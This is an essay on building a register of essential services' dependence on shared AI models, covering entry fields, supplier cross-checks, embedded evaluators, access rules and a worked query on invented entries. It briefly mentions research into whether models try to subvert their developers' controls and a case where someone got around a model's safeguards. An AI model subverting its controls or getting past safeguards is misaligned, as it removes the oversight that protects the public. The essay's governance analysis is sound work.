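Both AI developers and the institutions that use AI need to report to the register, because a developer does not know what a hospital would do if the model stopped. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A reporting duty on large developers would be easy to enforce because there are few of them.

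The next choice is the threshold for including a model. McKernon and colleagues would include one if its size, training data or the computing power used to train it passed a set level, and they advise extra caution over AI for high-risk fields. Those measures approximate capability, which matters if the worry is what a powerful model could do, but they are a poor guide to dependence. A hospital depends more on a small scoring formula that decides which patients a nurse sees first than on a large language model that drafts its newsletter.

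The EU's chemicals register has an easier threshold to copy. Companies must register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year, which they can check without judging how dangerous it is. A register of AI dependencies could likewise cover any AI system whose output changes a decision or action in a listed essential service, if that service reaches at least 1,000 people. Institutions would report the facts, and the authority would decide how much is at stake. The authority would also need the power to add smaller organisations to the register, such as a drug wholesaler that three hospitals rely on.

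Cost is the usual objection to a wide threshold. If 5,000 institutions each reported 20 uses and spent four hours a year on each use, at $75 an hour, the total would be $30 million a year. If they had to report every AI use, and averaged 300 each, it would be $450 million, most of it spent reporting note-taking tools. An institution with nothing to report should still sign a statement saying so, because California ended up with an empty list after accepting empty returns that nobody had signed or questioned.

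### The smallest useful entry

Seven fields are enough to find the worst problems. Here is an invented entry for hospital software that sorts referral letters from family doctors:

| Field | What the entry holds |
|---|---|
| Service | Specialist care for 400,000 people; delay could harm some patients within days |
| Decision supported | Which letters a nurse reads today and which wait up to three weeks |
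| System and underlying model | Letter-sorting software, version 6; Model A |
| Ground for trust | The supplier's own tests; no complaints |
| Last independent test | None |
| Fallback and last drill | Nurses read every letter; never tried |
| Accountable person | Director of outpatient services |

The first field records the number of people affected and the time until harm, so the authority can rate the stakes without relying on the hospital's tier. The test and drill fields record dates because an official can ask for evidence that supports a date.

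The underlying model is the hardest field to fill. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, compare the problem with a food recall. Each manufacturer records the supplier and batch number of its own ingredients, so a contaminated batch can be traced to every product that contains it, even if no single company knows the whole chain. Similarly, the hospital can name its software, the software company can name the model, and the authority can join the two records.

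Sheh and Geappen divide the AI supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and list the roles in each, such as creating, hosting or using, to help people without AI expertise work out whom to ask. A first version of the register could cover only programs and models, and add data and infrastructure later.

SPDX and CycloneDX, two standards for listing software components, now have fields for machine-learning models. A community group under the US cybersecurity agency CISA has been working on a similar list for AI, and a British project, TAIBOM, aims to describe the whole chain from training data to results. A register can borrow identifiers from these formats, but they can't replace its entries, because SPDX and CycloneDX mostly describe what went into a system and not what anyone uses it for.

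The field also has to be exact. *Model Maps* (2026), a proposal for documenting which models and data a new model derives from, criticises a California law for requiring developers to disclose, for example, only whether they used synthetic data, and not its exact source. An entry that reads "uses a large language model" would have the same fault, and nobody could group entries by it.

Even an accurate entry will soon be out of date, since suppliers may change their models several times a year. The twice-yearly review that McKernon and colleagues propose would leave an entry wrong for months. New South Wales, Australia, has stricter rules. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), agencies there must attest to their compliance every year, starting in October 2027, and must reassess a use whenever its risk, context or functionality changes, which works only if they notice the change.

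It is easier to make the supplier responsible for recording when a model last changed. Suppose 400 entries point to one model that changes every quarter. The supplier would update one model record four times a year, whereas institutions updating their own entries would have to make 1,600 updates, many of them late. The authority's software can then use the model record to mark every test older than the latest change.

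### Who verifies the entries

Self-reporting takes few resources, and only the institution knows what it uses a system for and whether it has tried the fallback. But agencies have left systems out of the American and Californian registers, sometimes when staff had those systems on an internal list, so somebody else has to check for omissions.

The AI suppliers' customer records are the best second source. Suppose a developer sells its model directly to 40 hospitals, banks and agencies, and also to 12 software companies that serve another 260. The developer's list covers only 40 of the 300 institutions that use the model, or 13%, so the authority also needs the software companies' lists. If 210 of the 300 have a register entry that names the model, the authority writes to the other 90 to ask what they use it for, as some will not use it for anything important.

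The comparison also works in the other direction. If a hospital names Model A but no supplier lists the hospital as a customer, either the hospital has named the wrong model or a company in between has not reported.

McKernon and colleagues suggest requiring organisations that use powerful models to verify that the developer has registered those models, much as banks have to verify who their customers are. A register of dependencies could reverse this and have suppliers ask customers in essential services for a register number. If a customer has none, the supplier should only have to tell the authority. Requiring it to refuse service could cause a hospital to lose a working system over paperwork.

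Suppliers will object that customer lists are commercial secrets. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the lists, but a weaker one to letting the authority compare them confidentially. Model names raise the same issue, and *Model Maps* acknowledges that developers may treat their dependencies as trade secrets. A vendor could tell the authority, but not the hospital, which model its product runs on. The hospital could then ask the authority whether its main tool and its backup share a model, and get a yes or no.

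Customer records don't show what a system is for, and they leave out models that an institution built itself or downloaded for free. Inspectors have to visit to find those models. If they visit 100 institutions at random and find that 30 left out at least one system they should have reported, then between about 21% and 40% of all institutions probably did the same. At two person-weeks a visit, the 100 visits would take four to five full-time staff for a year.

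Public documents offer an easy extra check on the register. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web month by month for news about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or partners with whom. From more than 13,000 documents, they mapped relationships among about 9,700 organisations. If a hospital has announced a partnership with a developer but has no entry in the register, an official can ask why. The absence of a link proves little, however. Cen and colleagues point out that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is best around the large developers, which are far along the supply chain from organisations such as a town's water company.

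### Checking a shared model once

If 300 institutions depend on one model, it makes little sense for each to test the model itself, and most could not do it well. One expert team could test each new version and send the results to all 300. Each institution would still have to test its own use of the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has warned that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

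The nearest precedent for the expert team dates from late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce and Apollo set out their terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), respectively. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further details of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

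| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six staff for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
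| Limits on publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |

The arrangements show that a developer can give outsiders access without revealing its secrets. They are weaker evidence that outsiders could do the work a register needs. Apollo, for example, is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, which is important but would not show a hospital whether Model A can recognise an urgent letter.

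The assessors also cannot show the public much of what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered. The categories Anthropic can redact include customer data, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). The public therefore cannot rely on an assessor's published report to find out who depends on a model.

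Critics consider OpenAI's version too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

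A more basic weakness is that the companies can withdraw. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment of four developers at once, any of which could have left partway through without the public learning of it. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. Anthropic compares its own arrangement to resident bank examiners, although a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

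Somebody also has to choose and pay the assessors. Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but donors may not want to fund routine checks of every version of every widely used model. Paid private assessors have a mixed record. McKernon and colleagues cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft, and prefer to keep a model registry inside government. But government capacity is small, and *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, argues that the $15 million budget of the US government's AI-testing centre is too little to assess model safety reliably.

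A workable compromise is for the authority to choose the assessors, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a legal right to send them in. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such assessors, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

Assessment results have to be specific enough to use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to confirm or refute particular claims by the developer. For a register, one claim might be that the new version of Model A sorts 99% of a fixed set of medical letters the same way as the old one. Apollo also warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A failed claim should lead to a warning for every institution whose register entry names the model.

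Unlike separate checks, a shared check could lead all 300 users to stop looking for a fault that the assessor missed. Each result should therefore list the model version and the tasks tested, and it should expire when the model changes. It would also help to have a second team repeat some of the tests.

### Who can read what

The best argument for keeping the register secret is that anyone who could search all of it for essential services without a working fallback would have a list of targets. McKernon and colleagues would keep even a registry of models confidential, but let anyone check whether a given model is on it.

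The danger of a leak is real but easy to overstate. Attackers can already learn a good deal from press releases about who uses which supplier, as Cen and colleagues' map shows. The register adds the fallback field and the ability to search across sectors. These two need the strictest protection, because a leak of the rest would do less damage.

Full secrecy also has a cost. Outsiders found contradictory ratings and deleted safeguards in the US government's register only because agencies had published them. A fair rule is to publish more where a system makes decisions about individuals, such as who loses a benefit, and less where the main danger is that a service stops. On that basis:

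| Reader | What they can read |
|---|---|
| The public | Which institutions report; entries for systems that help decide individual cases, including test dates; totals for everything else |
| Each institution | Its own entries, warnings about the models it uses, and how many others nearby use the same ones |
| A sector's regulator | All entries in its sector |
| Assessors of a shared model | Every use of that model, without the institutions' names |
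| A small central team | Everything, including fallbacks, with a record of each search |

### A worked query on ten invented entries

Suppose four institutions in one region have reported ten uses between them. All the data here are invented.

| Entry | Use | Own tier | Worst plausible result | Underlying model | Last independent test | Last fallback drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Bank: freezes accounts for suspected fraud | High | 108,000 customers lose access to their money | Bank's own | Aug 2026 | Mar 2026 |
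| B2 | Bank: drafts credit memos | Medium | Some loans are late; officers edit every memo | Model A | June 2026 | Apr 2026 |
| H1 | Hospital: sepsis alert | High | Deaths | Records supplier's | May 2026 | Jan 2026 |
| H2 | Hospital: sorts referral letters | Low | Deaths | Model A | None | Never |
| H3 | Hospital: forecasts arrivals to set nurses' shifts | Medium | Deaths, if wards are short of nurses | Records supplier's | Sept 2026 | Never |
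| G1 | Grid operator: forecasts demand | High | Power cuts | Operator's own | July 2026 | Oct 2026 |
| G2 | Grid operator: ranks fault reports from the public | Low | Deaths from fallen live wires | Model A | None | Never |
| G3 | Grid operator: estimates readings from failed sensors | Medium | Power cuts | Model B | None | Never |
| S1 | Benefits agency: suspends payments on a fraud score | Medium | 6,000 people lose income | Supplier will not say | None | Never |
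| S2 | Benefits agency: reads handwritten claim forms | Medium | 30,000 payments are late | Model A | Mar 2026 | May 2026 |

On 1 December 2026 the central team searches for entries that are high-stakes and have neither an adequate test nor a tested fallback. Each of those terms needs a rule that a computer can apply:

- An entry is high-stakes if a failure could cause deaths, interrupt an essential service, or harm the money or rights of at least 1,000 people. Everything but B2 qualifies, which leaves nine.
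- A test is adequate if someone independent carried it out on this use after the model last changed. Model A's developer changed it on 14 September, so the March test of S2 no longer counts. H2, G2, G3, S1 and S2 remain.
- A fallback is tested if the institution has drilled it in the past year. S2 drops out, because agency staff typed in the forms by hand for a day in May.

That leaves four hits, which the team groups by model:

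| Underlying model | Hits |
|---|---|
| Model A | H2, G2 |
| Model B | G3 |
| Unknown | S1 |

One of the hits is H2, the letter sorter, which the hospital wrongly put in its bottom tier because sorting mail sounded like office work. The hospital receives 60,000 letters a year, about 2,400 of them urgent. If the software marks 5% of the urgent ones as routine, 120 patients a year wait up to three weeks when they should be seen within days. The grid operator made the same mistake with G2. Neither institution could have known that both systems run on the same model.

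G3 is a false alarm. The authority calls the control room and learns that other software compares every estimated reading with a calculation from the physics of the network and rejects any that do not fit. Operators also work from the calculation alone for a day each month, during maintenance. The person who filled in the entry thought "independent test" meant one by an outside firm and that a routine practice did not count as a drill. The authority corrects the entry and rewrites its instructions.

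The suppliers' records then identify the unknown model. The company that sells the benefits agency its fraud score is a customer of Model A's developer, and it confirms that the score runs on Model A. All three remaining hits now share one model.

The records also show a dependency that nobody reported. A telephone company on the developer's list provides the grid operator's emergency line, and it has used Model A to answer and direct calls since an update in May. The operator planned to have people report fallen wires by phone if the fault-ranking system stopped, so one failure at Model A's developer would disable both the system and its fallback.

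The register initially listed Model A for four of its ten entries. After the matching, it listed Model A for six of the eleven known systems. These six systems are at the bank and at three institutions that provide emergency or income services.

### What a flag triggers

A flag should first lead to questions, with answers due in perhaps ten working days. One of the four hits above was a false alarm. If a national register of 100,000 entries produced 4,000 flags and the same share were false, automatic limits would wrongly restrict 1,000 systems. At two hours a call, following up 4,000 flags would take about five people a full year. They could start with the models that have the most high-stakes hits.

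If the answers do not settle the matter, the next step is a withdrawal drill, in which the institution turns the system off for a set time and runs the fallback at full volume. The grid operator might find that its plan works on a calm day but fails in a storm. Eight people would need more than six hours to read 3,000 fault reports at a minute each, so a report of a live wire outside a school could go unread for hours. The hospital would learn that 250 letters a day, at four minutes each, take up more than two full-time nurses.

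Some drills should cover every user of a model on the same day, since a bank, a hospital and a benefits agency may all be counting on the same temporary staff. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 is a good reason to hold them. According to Third Way, the US government's order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials, and did not result from any systematic evaluation. An institution that had watched the test results carefully would have had no warning.

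The third step is to limit how a system is used, and the limit can be small. The hospital could keep its letter sorter but, until somebody has tested it, have a nurse glance within a day at every letter it marks "routine". The benefits agency could stop suspending payments based on its score alone. Orders to switch a system off should be rare and given only where the fallback has passed a drill.

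Institutions will try to avoid flags. They can't choose a lower label, because the authority works out the stakes from the facts they report, but they can understate those facts or record a meeting as a drill. To check a drill, inspectors can ask to see the staff rota and the work done that day. It also helps to treat institutions more leniently when they report honestly. An institution that reports a weakness itself might get six months to fix it, while one whose unreported dependency turns up in a supplier's records would get an inspection.

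McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of turnover for failing to register a model. Such fines suit AI companies and banks. A fine on a hospital or benefits agency takes money from patients and claimants, so for public bodies it would be better to publish the name of the accountable person and the date the entry became overdue.

People may also mistake an entry without a flag for an approved one. The authority should never describe unflagged entries as approved, and each year it should check a random sample of them. If 8 out of 100 turn out to deserve a flag, thousands of others probably do too, and the flagging rules need changing.

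### Cheaper substitutes

A government that doubts whether a register is worth the cost has four cheaper options. Applied to the invented region, they would have given different parts of the picture:

| Substitute | What it would have found | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sample survey | The share of institutions with untested fallbacks | Which institutions share Model A; the emergency line |
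| Incident reports | A joint outage, once it had happened | Urgent letters marked as routine, which nobody notices |
| Drill that blocks Model A for an hour | The emergency line and the letter sorter, if both were busy at the time | Wrong answers from systems that keep running |
| Map from public documents | Deals that the suppliers had announced | Private contracts, fallbacks and tests |

The survey is the cheapest option. If 1,000 institutions spend ten hours each at $75 an hour, it costs them $750,000 in total, a fortieth of the register's $30 million, and the results would be accurate to about three percentage points. It is the right tool for finding out whether a country has a problem. A survey that collects each institution's name and the model it uses, so that officials can act on the answers, is a small register.

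Drills are the only one of the four that can reveal a dependency nobody knows about, not even the suppliers. They also produce evidence that is hard to fake, but they are disruptive and don't show whether a system is accurate. To check accuracy, somebody has to record what each system decides and who last tested it, so the case for a full register rests mostly on systems that make errors without anyone noticing.

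A sensible first step would be a trial in one region. The authority would collect customer records from the largest developers and the software companies that build on them, block one widely used model for an hour at a quiet time, and compare the results with the lists that local institutions already keep. If those lists already contained nine out of ten of the systems the trial found, a national register would add little for its cost. If they contained only half, as a list based on a single search easily might, the authority would have good reason to continue and a tested set of forms to use.
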